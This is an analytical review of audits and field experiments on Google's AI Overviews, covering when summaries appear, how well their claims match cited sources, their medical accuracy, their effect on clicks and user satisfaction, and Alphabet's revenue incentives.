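Some of the trending queries came up on more than one day, so Xu and colleagues could compare 17,867 pairs of searches for the same words. Google made the same decision about whether to show an overview in 95.9% of the pairs. That is well above the roughly 75% agreement expected by chance, which is itself high because most trending queries don't get an overview.

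When both searches in a pair produced an overview, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages in only 0.24%. Many of these queries concerned news, so some changes were necessary updates. But a company that has a person approve one summary for a query can't assume the next user will see the same one.

The crawler also found seven result pages whose code contained the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", hidden from the user. Journalists saw the same message when they searched for President Trump's mental health. It may mean that Google had begun to prepare an overview for those seven queries and then stopped, though it doesn't show why.

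### Whether Google avoids politics and breaking news

In the trending sample, 7.5% of political queries and 9.6% of law and government queries got an overview. Rates were similar for sport (9.8%) and climate (7.4%, mostly weather forecasts), where sensitivity is an unlikely explanation. Xu and colleagues describe rates for politically sensitive topics as "markedly" lower and suggest that undisclosed editorial discretion is the reason, but the difference is smaller than that description implies.

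Query length is a simpler explanation for the low coverage of trending political queries. These queries are often just a politician's name, and only 3.4% of all two-word queries got an overview. Grossman and colleagues asked "What is the politician [NAME] known for?" about nearly 1,000 members of Congress and defeated candidates, and 93.8% of these questions got an overview. So Google had no general block on politicians in December 2025. It could still have a narrower rule, such as one on allegations against a candidate. Finding such a rule would require comparing pairs of queries that have the same length and form and differ only in subject.

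Google doesn't seem to withhold overviews from controversial questions either. The benchmark's debate questions usually got one, and 33.4% of those overviews began with a yes or a no, on questions such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Evidence alone can't settle such questions. An overview that sets out both sides could be useful, but one that opens with a verdict is hard to defend.

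There is better evidence that Google is cautious about breaking news. Among queries that had started trending within the past five days, 4.8% got an overview, compared with 12.7% of those trending for longer. This is consistent with Google waiting for reliable reports, as its policy on current events suggests. But it doesn't always wait. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Google answered the query "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" by declaring Paul the winner. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. The query also had a false premise, since nobody had won yet.

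Coverage can also go up during a news event. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission, 32.1% of trending queries got an overview, more than twice the average. Unlike a disaster, a planned launch has good pages about its schedule and crew long beforehand, so the higher rate may have been reasonable. The audit doesn't separate questions about the plan from questions about what was happening that day.

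### Health queries on Google and Baidu

Google sets a higher bar for sources on health queries, but no audit suggests that it therefore withholds many summaries. In the trending sample, 26.6% of health queries got an overview, twice the average. Popular queries about high blood pressure, cancer and diabetes got one about 90% of the time in May 2026, according to Zha and Chang. In September, Agnoli and colleagues found overviews for 96.4% of their questions, which included possible emergencies.

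Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of the overviews for questions they classed as high risk cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. If high-risk questions had to meet a higher standard for supporting information, their percentage should be the lower one. Question length explains part of the difference, since questions with uncited overviews averaged 74 words and those with cited overviews averaged 41. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of overviews lacked a citation, and these uncited overviews were less concentrated in the high-risk group.

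Zha and Chang divided their queries into four categories: common conditions; controversial conditions, such as long COVID; topics on which the law varies, such as abortion; and Traditional Chinese Medicine. The share of queries for which Google showed a summary fell steadily across these categories, from about 90% for common conditions to about 42% for Traditional Chinese Medicine. Zha and Chang suggest that Google may be more cautious where the medical evidence is contested.

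That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The comparison used the ten most popular searches for each topic, and many people who search for acupuncture or cupping may want a local clinic or a set of cups. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on only 48.8% of searches for local services, which are not medically sensitive. Each category also had just 30 distinct English queries. A fairer test would use the same question for every treatment, such as "does it work for back pain".

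Baidu matched Google's coverage of common conditions and had its lowest coverage on legally variable topics, but it covered Traditional Chinese Medicine more often than Google did. Its answers there were more favorable to the treatments than Google's, though they also gave clearer safety warnings, and they cited only about one source each. Li and colleagues found that Baidu's coverage of Chinese queries was highest for health, at 97.7%, and lowest for shopping, at 70.6%, although some topics contained as few as 10 queries. For the same queries in English, Baidu's overall coverage was 4.0%. Searching from Italy may have affected that result, but a gap this large probably has more to do with the languages Baidu chose to support than with the quality of English pages.

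### The Covid reversal

Aral and colleagues found overviews on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and on 66% of the same queries in 2025.

The result rests on only 74 queries, each searched in seven countries, so 1% of the 518 searches is about half a dozen overviews. But 51% of other health queries got an overview in 2024, and that difference is much too large to be luck. Google must have been treating Covid differently, most likely by blocking overviews for it.

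Something specific to Covid must have changed, because general expansion alone can't explain the increase. Coverage of other health queries rose by 42% in relative terms, and the same growth would have taken Covid coverage from 1% to about 1.5%. By late 2025, Covid coverage was close to that of other health topics, as one would expect if Google had removed a block and then applied its usual rules.

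Aral and colleagues link the change to US politics. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an executive order condemning the previous administration's pressure on technology companies over Covid misinformation. Aral and colleagues write that exposure to AI answers about Covid then jumped "almost overnight". But their first round of searches ended on 8 November 2024 and the next began on 28 August 2025. Google could have relaxed its policy suddenly or gradually at any time in the nearly ten months between, including before the order.

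Several other explanations fit the two measurements equally well. Coverage rose in every topic and every country, so Google may have lifted several blocks as part of that expansion, after improving its model or its checks. It may also have stopped treating Covid as a fast-moving news story, which would have been sensible by 2025. Trump's order applied to the US government, whereas the change was worldwide. Google might well keep one policy for all countries, though.

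Daily records from around 20 January 2025 could test the political explanation, and companies that track search results for website owners may have saved the relevant pages. If overviews also appeared at that time on subjects that Google had blocked for reasons unrelated to the order, a general relaxation would be more likely. Aral and colleagues have found good evidence that Google made an important change without announcing it, and their case for publishing coverage by topic doesn't depend on why Google made the change.

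The new Covid summaries were unusually hard to check because only half of them showed references, compared with 92% of summaries on other subjects.

### Whether low coverage makes summaries safer

Xu and colleagues compared the share of queries that received a summary with the share of supported claims in each of their 19 categories. The correlation was 0.313, with a p-value of 0.192, and they concluded that the two are "largely independent". One might expect a negative correlation if Google withholds summaries whenever its confidence is low, because the summaries it does show should then be reliable, particularly in categories where it withholds many.

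Nineteen data points are too few for that conclusion. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.67. If it were 0.5, a test of this size would fail to detect it about four times in ten. The calculation also gives the same weight to Beauty and Fashion, which had five overviews, as to Sports, which had 2,782. The figure for climate is wrong as a measure of Google's accuracy, for a reason explained below.

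A larger sample of categories wouldn't show whether Google withholds the worse drafts either. If Google applied one good threshold to everything, it would withhold many drafts in difficult categories and few in easy ones, and the summaries it showed would be about equally reliable in all of them. Coverage and reliability would then be unrelated because the trigger was working. Answering the question requires comparing the summaries Google showed with the drafts it discarded.

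### How many claims lack support

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split each summary into individual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. Of the 98,020 claims checked, 11.0% were unsupported, which is the one-in-nine figure mentioned earlier. That is about 1.4 per summary.

The failures were of three kinds. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim. For example, one overview said that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. Another 2.7% contradicted a source. One overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but the cited pages said it would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other.

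The unsupported claims were clustered. If they had been spread at random, about 22% of summaries with 13 claims would have had none, but 41.9% of all summaries had none. In 2.7% of summaries, fewer than half of the claims were supported. Clustering makes withholding more useful, because removing a few very bad summaries would remove a disproportionate share of the errors. A rule that discarded every draft with an unsupported claim would be far too strict, since it would have withheld 58% of the summaries.

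The true rate could be higher or lower than 11.0%. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, so a claim from YouTube counted as unsupported. If every unsupported or contradicted claim in a summary that cited such a site was supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages had also changed by the time the researchers read them. This made the result for climate unreliable, because fewer than half of the claims appeared to be supported after the weather forecasts changed. On the other hand, the claim-splitting software missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of summaries. If those facts failed at the same rate, the average summary contained about 1.7 unsupported claims.

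The checking model seems reliable. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98, and both mistakes favored Google.

Health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%, but that figure came from only 74 overviews on trending queries. Agnoli and colleagues examined 3,474 overviews and estimated that a cited page supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations (plausible range 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

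The two audits differ in ways that would produce a gap. Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions, many of which no single web page addresses. They also checked whole statements, whereas Xu and colleagues checked single claims, so a statement with two claims could fail on either one. Their software was also stricter than human reviewers, although they corrected for this in the estimate of 56.7%. Agnoli and colleagues cite a test by the company Oumi, featured in The New York Times, in which the same software found 67% of statements supported. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, because human reviewers judged only 67 of a sample of 100 statements to be supported. Overviews seem to follow their sources closely on popular topics and much less closely on complicated medical questions.

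### Accuracy against doctors' standards

Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews for accuracy as well as support, which makes theirs the most useful test of Google's recent models. Each question came with a list of things doctors wanted an answer to include or avoid. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Another language model did the grading, and in a separate check it agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with each other.

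The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They lost points mostly for missing content, and the doctors had written the lists with longer chatbot answers in mind, so the score understates the overviews' quality. The error figures are more informative. On a general test for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, doctors had named specific inaccurate or dangerous claims that an answer might make, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. An audit that used only the general test would have missed many of these errors.

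For questions that described a possible emergency, the overview advised seeking care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. In the theory section's example, where a wrong answer does fifty times as much harm as a right one does good, the highest acceptable error rate is about 3% even if the links would leave the user worse off, and the overview's failure rate of 5.1% is above that. However, missing the right urgency will not always do so much harm. The audit also didn't test whether someone who read the first few links would have understood the urgency any better, so the result can't show whether Google should withhold these summaries.

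Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google disable overviews for questions that are too complex or risky. Their evidence is stronger for complexity. Overviews earned 76.7% of the points for accuracy and completeness on the simplest questions, 28.8% on those of medium complexity, and 35.7% on the most complex. However, the simplest questions also had easier grading criteria. Scores didn't fall as risk increased, so any case for a higher threshold for showing overviews on risky questions would have to be based on the harm an error would do.

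More surprisingly, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between an overview's accuracy score and the share of its statements that its sources supported. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as those with them. The model may have written largely from its training and attached the sources afterward. If so, comparing a draft with its sources would be a poor way to choose which health summaries to withhold, because it would remove good and bad ones at about the same rate. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since both measurements contain errors and the overviews lost points mostly for omissions, which a support check can't detect. Among the shorter questions, though, the correlation was still only 0.06.

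### The dispute over source credibility

The case for withholding a summary also depends on the links that would replace it. Xu and colleagues scored websites on a 0-to-1 scale that combines several expert and public ratings, in which Reuters gets 1.000 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for those on the first page of results, which would weaken the case for withholding.

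Few people read the whole first page, though, which in this audit had about 32 links, half of them to social media and video sites. The advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the links near the top.

| First-page links compared | Sites cited in overviews | First-page sites |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
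| All links | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The table's averages give each query equal weight, so the last row differs slightly from the figures above. The first three links tend to lead to slightly more credible sites than those the overview cites.

Aral and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the full-page comparison, finding that overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary results did. Their ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources, and covered only about a fifth of the sites in each group. They also combined its medium and low ratings as "low credibility", so a decent but inconsistent news site counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories.

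The choice of ratings doesn't explain the disagreement, because Xu and colleagues also tried Media Bias/Fact Check and still found that overviews cited better sites than the full page. A third rating system, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference. The definition of the first page may matter more. Grossman and colleagues used the same data service as Aral and colleagues, and it returned about nine ordinary results per query instead of 32. The audits also took place months apart and used very different queries.

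The other two comparisons fall between these results. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues used checklists for medical websites to compare the pages cited in health overviews with the top five links. The linked pages did better on four of six criteria, but the differences were small. Overviews cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD more often, while the top links more often led to hospitals and government agencies.

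On this evidence, users who get links instead of a summary see sources of about the same quality, or slightly better ones if they stay near the top of the page, so source credibility is a weak argument for or against showing a summary. All of these scores also rate a website or the way a page presents itself, not whether what the page says about the question is true. A hospital's website can be excellent and still not mention the drug a user asks about.

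## Field experiments on what changes when the summary is hidden

Audits can compare a summary with the links around it, but they can't show whether people would click more, search again or give up if the summary were missing. Google could find out with an experiment on millions of users. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran an experiment from outside Google, using a browser extension.

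### The extension experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and desktop Chrome as their only browser. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers removed 19 people who rate search results for Google because their searches would not be typical.

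The extension assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the hidden group, so the researchers could compare searches that triggered an overview in both groups. On searches that triggered no overview, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups clicked at about the same rate, as expected.

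Google showed or would have shown an overview on about 41% of searches. On those searches, according to the revised results in Agarwal (2026), *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, an overview cut organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) by 39.8%, from 0.62 to 0.37 per search. It also raised the share of searches without such a click by 34.5%, from 54% to 73%.

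The April version of the paper gives totals per person with standard errors, which are enough to calculate 95% confidence intervals. On searches that trigger an overview, people who saw overviews made about 16 outside clicks in two weeks. Hiding the overviews added 7.6 clicks, with an interval of 3.6 to 11.5. Overviews therefore cut clicks per person by about 32%, with a plausible range of 18% to 42%. This reduction is smaller than the reduction per search because people in the hidden group made slightly fewer such searches.

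The finding that overviews don't change how often people search is much less certain. People with overviews made 98 searches on average, and people without them made 5 fewer, but the interval runs from 22 fewer to 12 more, so overviews could be increasing searches by more than a quarter or reducing them by a tenth. Ad clicks didn't measurably change either, but they were so rare (about 0.02 per search in both groups) that the experiment could easily have missed a sizable relative change.

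Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Hiding one there raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google chose the positions, so searches with an overview at the top may differ from those with one lower down. Still, the result suggests that moving a doubtful summary down the page, as DuckDuckGo does, could have much of the effect of withholding it.

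When the overview was hidden, the additional clicks went mostly to the top links. Clicks on the first result nearly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. Since the audits found the top links about as credible as the sites that overviews cite, the people who clicked them probably didn't end up on worse sources.

### Why Pew's comparison is weaker evidence

Before this experiment, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center's panel. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session more often after a page with an overview (26% versus 16%).

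These figures compare different searches. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may get an overview and click nothing, but might also have clicked nothing if a featured snippet had given the number. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the query's length and grammar, whether it was a question, and each person's habits, and the differences remained. But they could not adjust for everything that affects both whether Google shows an overview and whether people click, and they write that their data cannot support causal claims. The delay in collecting the result pages will have mislabeled some searches, but this is a smaller problem because random mislabeling usually shrinks a real difference instead of creating a false one.

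Google told reporters that Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" (PPC Land). The complaint about the queries is not very convincing because Pew recruited its panel from a random sample of addresses and recorded whatever the members searched for. Its participants are probably more typical than people who take paid surveys on Prolific.

In Agarwal and Sen's data, a simple comparison like Pew's comes close to the randomized result, though only the experiment could show this. Within the group that saw Google unchanged, searches with an overview had 40% fewer outside clicks than searches without one. The randomized comparison in the same version of the paper gives 38%. For searches that ended without a click, the gap is 22 percentage points in the simple comparison and 18 in the randomized one.

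### Whether the lost clicks were worth having

Google's main reply to reports of lost traffic is that the remaining clicks are better. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, made this argument in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August 2025, after Pew's findings and before the extension experiment. Reid wrote, without giving numbers, that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where people don't quickly click back.

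The experiment's results are compatible with a stable total number of outside clicks. Across all searches, including those for which Google generated no overview, people made 0.52 outside clicks per search when Google was unchanged and 0.64 when the extension hid the overviews. If overviews had that effect on everyone, 23% more searches would offset it, and Reid says people are searching more.

The claim that overviews mainly remove visits people would have abandoned at once is easier to test. If it is true, the extra clicks in the hidden group should look worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that, in both groups of the revised paper, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the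 websites was also similar. If half of the extra clicks had been ten-second visits, the share of such visits in the hidden group would have been about 31%.

In an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen acknowledged that Google might be measuring something else. The extension could not record whether people bought anything, and clicks on links inside the overviews were too few to study separately. But any explanation would have to account for why people's behavior right after clicking did not differ. This suggests that people who get only links make real use of them.

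### Whether equal satisfaction means equal value

After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were about 4 on a five-point scale in both the unchanged group and the hidden group. Radsch, who had discussed the paper at a seminar, called the results "unambiguous" in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) and wrote that users gain nothing measurable from overviews. Users may still benefit in ways the experiment did not measure.

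A survey that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers should decide in advance what range of differences would be too small to matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. The plan that Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* sets no such range. It bases the sample size on clicks and lists the survey as a secondary outcome. It called for about 1,500 people, but the study ended up with 1,065.

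The revised paper describes the survey results as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the differences are close to zero and the intervals are narrow. About 320 people in each group stayed for two weeks and answered the survey. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a reasonable guess for a five-point scale, the interval would extend roughly 0.14 points either side of the estimate. Suppose an overview raises the rating of each search that has one by 0.3 points. Because only 41% of searches have one, a person's average rating would rise by 0.12 points, and the survey would more likely than not fail to detect that.

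The ratings could also miss a benefit that people had forgotten. Agarwal told Seufert that an overview might be slightly more convenient at the time, but that people might not remember this two weeks later. Almost nobody noticed the change, so some people may have based their ratings on a general opinion of Google formed over many years.

The survey can detect large effects, because people in the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings. Hiding overviews therefore probably caused no large loss that people noticed, but it could have caused a small one, such as a few extra seconds on each search.

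### What this says about the links-only page

In the formula from the theory section, v is the value of the links-only page. If people are about equally well off with and without summaries, then v is close to the average value of the summaries Google shows. Suppose 90% of those summaries are right, and a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The summaries are then worth 0.80 on average, so v would also be about 0.80, compared with the 0.60 used in the earlier examples. That would raise the confidence needed to show an answer from 80% to 90%.

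This is only a rough guide, because people could rate only what they noticed. Someone who reads a false summary and never finds out may still be satisfied. Agarwal and Sen did not test whether people in either group ended up with correct information, which is the measurement most needed for the formula.

The average effect of hiding summaries is also of little use for deciding where to set the threshold. Suppose that, out of 100 summaries, 90 are each 0.1 units better than the links and ten are each 0.9 units worse. Hiding all 100 would make no difference on average, but hiding only the ten bad ones would gain 9 units. The extension hid every summary, whereas a higher threshold would hide only those with the lowest confidence scores.

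A better test for setting the threshold would randomly show or withhold the summary for searches that score just above or just below it. The company should lower the threshold if people did better with the summary and raise it if they did worse. Only the search company could run this test. Agarwal and Sen's experiment also provides no evidence about searches for which Google withheld the summary, since the extension had no summary to hide.

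Hiding the overviews on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total, added 0.26 clicks to outside websites per search. Searches for a particular website and searches to buy or do something showed no clear change, but these samples were small. A thousand people are too few to compare health searches with searches for film times, though the value of the links probably varies a great deal between the two.

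The two-week results also may not hold over longer periods. When the researchers swapped the groups afterward, clicks fell among people who now saw overviews and rose among those who no longer did, so the effect appears and reverses quickly. Sen told Seufert that it could shrink if people learn to scroll past overviews, or grow if search becomes more like AI Mode. The experiment also left the web unchanged. If summaries reduced visits for years, as publishers complain, some of the linked pages might disappear, and v would fall.

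### People sent to AI Mode

The table shows the results for all searches in the April version of the paper, whether or not they triggered an overview.

| | Google unchanged | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without an outside click | 60% | 50% | 70% |

The AI Mode figure probably overstates clicks, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. AI Mode also lowered ratings by 1.14 points for overall satisfaction, 1.15 for the quality of information and 0.87 for ease of finding it. Many people in this group uninstalled the extension or added another one to get ordinary results back. Those who stayed presumably disliked AI Mode less, so the average person's rating would have been lower.

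The results show that people are much less satisfied when they can't get a links-only page for the searches that need one. The extension forced AI Mode on every search, including searches for a particular website, so the results don't show that AI Mode is bad for people who choose it.

Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, summarizes a second experiment, a preregistered study of 1,100 Google users by Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues. Removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches with a click to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10 points in the table. Giving people only AI Mode lowered that share by 18.8 points, reduced their trust and satisfaction, and raised their use of competing search engines by 11.2 points. People complained that it was hard to reach specific websites.

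### When no click means success

A search without a click can mean that the page answered the question, which researchers call good abandonment, or that the person gave up. More searching is just as hard to interpret, as an experiment on The Washington Post's website shows. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's archive in late 2024. Some saw only ordinary results, and others also saw a generated answer above them.

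Readers with generated answers searched 29% more. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but 6% more in total. Follow-up searches without an article click became 11 percentage points more common. These readers may have searched again because something in the answer made them curious, or because the answer didn't help. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, which doesn't show which explanation is right either. Lee and colleagues also report that readers consumed 82% more information, but they count a generated answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, even if nobody reads it.

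Microsoft has tried to separate the two kinds of abandonment. For *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click to be successful, and 6.5% of the queries with a click to be unsuccessful. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches.

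In Agarwal and Sen's study, 46% of the affected searches had a click when overviews were hidden. At Microsoft's rates, about 72% of these searches would succeed. With overviews, only 27% had a click, so the success rate among searches without a click would have to rise from 53% to about 64% to reach the same 72%. That seems quite possible, since the page now contains an answer. The fall in clicks therefore doesn't show on its own whether people are better or worse off.

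Hwang and colleagues then trained software to predict the judges' decisions from what people do on the page. The software rates an abandoned query as more likely to be a success if the person spent time on the results without scrolling far and didn't rephrase the query in a way that suggested they were struggling. A session's score is the average of its queries' scores. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing successes and failures, so random guessing would score 0.50. On abandoned queries, the software scored 0.68 and an older rule scored 0.45.

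A score of 0.68 is useful, but errors at that rate make real changes look smaller. A true rise of 10 percentage points in good abandonment would appear as a rise of only 3.6 points. A company would need a large experiment to detect it, and could easily conclude that a useful summary had made no difference.

The researchers checked the new measure against 12 randomized experiments in which the number of sessions per user had changed significantly. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one. In the other four, the new measure showed no significant change. It agreed with sessions per user in six of the seven experiments that changed the ranking or presentation of results, but in only one of the five that changed something else. Sessions per user is an imperfect standard too, because people might return more often if their first search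 failed.

In one of Microsoft's ranking experiments, clicks went up but predicted good abandonment went down, so a team that looked only at clicks would have seen a clear improvement. In another, clicks got worse while good abandonment improved. Both times, the team investigated further before deciding whether to release the change.

This measure is particularly hard to use when a summary is hidden, because hiding it shortens the page and changes how far people scroll and how long they stay, whether or not they find what they want. Hwang and colleagues warn about such effects and don't use the measure when a change affects whether the software can collect the signals it needs. The judges also worked from what they could see in each session, so someone who read a wrong answer, believed it and left would probably have looked like a success to them.

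### When people believe a wrong summary

The harm of a wrong summary depends on how many people believe it. Aral and colleagues report that references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, but Agnoli and colleagues found that health overviews with references were almost no more accurate than those without.

Few people use the references to check an answer. According to Radsch, citations inside the overviews received about 7% of the outside clicks on searches with overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. That works out to fewer than 3 clicks for every 100 overviews. People can also check an answer by opening the ordinary links, but on 73% of these searches they opened no outside page.

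This limits how much a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" can do. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit, links alone are worth 0.6, and a wrong answer does 4 units of harm to someone who believes it and none to someone who checks it and finds the error. If nobody checks, showing the answer is worthwhile only at 92% confidence or higher. That threshold falls to 91% if one person in ten catches the error, and only to 87% even if half do.

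Tone may matter as well. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used a language model asked for and saw a narrower set of views than people who used ordinary search results. Opinionated answers also tended to reinforce what people already thought. An overview that opens with a yes or a no on a debate question, as many did in Grossman and colleagues' audit, could therefore do harm even if it contains no false statements.

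To measure reliance directly, researchers would give some people a correct summary, some a wrong one and some only links, then ask them all the same factual question. If 60% answered wrongly after seeing the wrong summary and 20% did after seeing only links, the summary would have misled 40 people in every 100. The links-only group is needed to estimate how many people would have answered wrongly anyway. Researchers can safely run this experiment with a question about a car's cargo space, as long as they correct the error afterward. They can't show a wrong drug dose to a parent who is about to use it, so for the most dangerous queries they would have to use invented scenarios, in which people may check more or less carefully than they would with a sick child.

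## Business records and legal disputes that bear on how often to answer

The experiments measure how summaries affect users, but a search company deciding how often to answer also considers its own revenue, costs and legal risks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, discusses some of these factors when it reports its earnings.

### What Alphabet tells investors

Alphabet argues that people like AI answers and therefore search more. Its chief executive, Pichai, opened the call for the third quarter of 2025 by crediting AI with "real business results across the company" (Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025)). According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, an executive then linked AI Overviews and AI Mode to growth in all queries, including commercial ones, "creating more opportunities for monetization". Search Engine Journal reported that Pichai said AI Overviews were having a stronger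 effect on query growth than before, especially among younger users. Two quarters later, Pichai told investors that people love the AI features and are "coming back to Search more" (*Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026)).

Search revenue has grown throughout. It rose 15% year over year in that 2025 quarter, 17% in the next (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*), and 19% in early 2026. Growth then slowed to 17% (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, when Search brought in $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

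Pichai said that the number of queries in that last quarter was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Growth in ad clicks, however, had slowed. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported from Alphabet's filing that paid clicks rose 8% and the price of each click rose 4%, which together account for the 12% rise in revenue. Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months, so they must have grown about 12% or 13% in the first half. The newest searches therefore seem to bring in fewer ad clicks than the older ones. One possible reason is that follow-up questions in AI Mode inflate the query count. If each one counts as a query, someone who asks one question and two follow-ups adds three queries, perhaps without seeing an ad worth clicking.

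These statements are good evidence of what Alphabet's executives believe, or at least want investors to believe, about AI answers and revenue. They are weaker evidence that the answers caused the growth, because they compare one year with another rather than searches with and without a summary. Agarwal and Sen did compare searches with and without summaries, but their estimate of the effect on search frequency was too imprecise to confirm or refute Pichai's claim. More searching also isn't proof that people are better off, because they can't switch AI Overviews off, and their continued use of Google shows only that they prefer it to leaving.

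### Whether advertising revenue drives coverage

Critics often claim that Google shows summaries to keep people on a page where it sells the ads. Some of the evidence fits this claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that Google's own ads still appear on pages with an overview, sometimes above it. At least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cite carry display ads, and their owners earn nothing from people who don't visit. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable change in clicks on sponsored links. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in 2025 that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search.

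If AI summaries leave ad revenue per search unchanged, advertising gives Google little reason to withhold them. Google would earn nothing extra on a search that shows a summary, but it would gain whenever summaries bring people back for another search.

Google also loses some ad revenue when people stay on its page, because it sells ads on other companies' websites and keeps a share of the money. Rijo reported that Google showed 14% fewer of these ads in the third quarter of 2026. AI summaries may have contributed, though the filing doesn't isolate their effect. This ad business is also much smaller than Search.

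The pattern of coverage is a more direct test of whether Google decides query by query to earn the most from ads. If it does, summaries should be common where they raise ad revenue and rare elsewhere. Grossman and colleagues found summaries much less often on product searches than on questions based on them. Google also shows summaries for a huge number of health questions and definitions, many of which can't earn much. Wide coverage of queries that earn little fits Alphabet's account better than a plan to profit from each page, but it also fits a plan to keep people in the habit of using Google and earn the money on other searches. The low coverage of product searches is ambiguous too, because Google may think summaries are less useful there or may be protecting its most valuable ads.

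Outsiders could separate these explanations by comparing questions that have the same form and difficulty but very different ad prices, such as "how do I choose a lawyer after a car accident" and "how do I choose a book for a long flight". Advertisers can look up estimated prices for search terms, so the test wouldn't require internal data. If summaries appeared steadily more or less often as the ad price rose, revenue would probably be affecting which queries get one. For now, revenue probably affects how much Google invests in summaries and how widely it launches them, but there is no good evidence that it determines whether a particular query gets one.

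### Chatbots and computing costs

Google has another business reason to answer: people can take their questions to a chatbot instead. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time the month before, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. If links-only pages do send people to chatbots, Google can lose future searches as well as the current one when it withholds a summary.

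Showing AI answers too often can also drive users to competitors. In the experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, people who could use only AI Mode turned to rival search engines more often.

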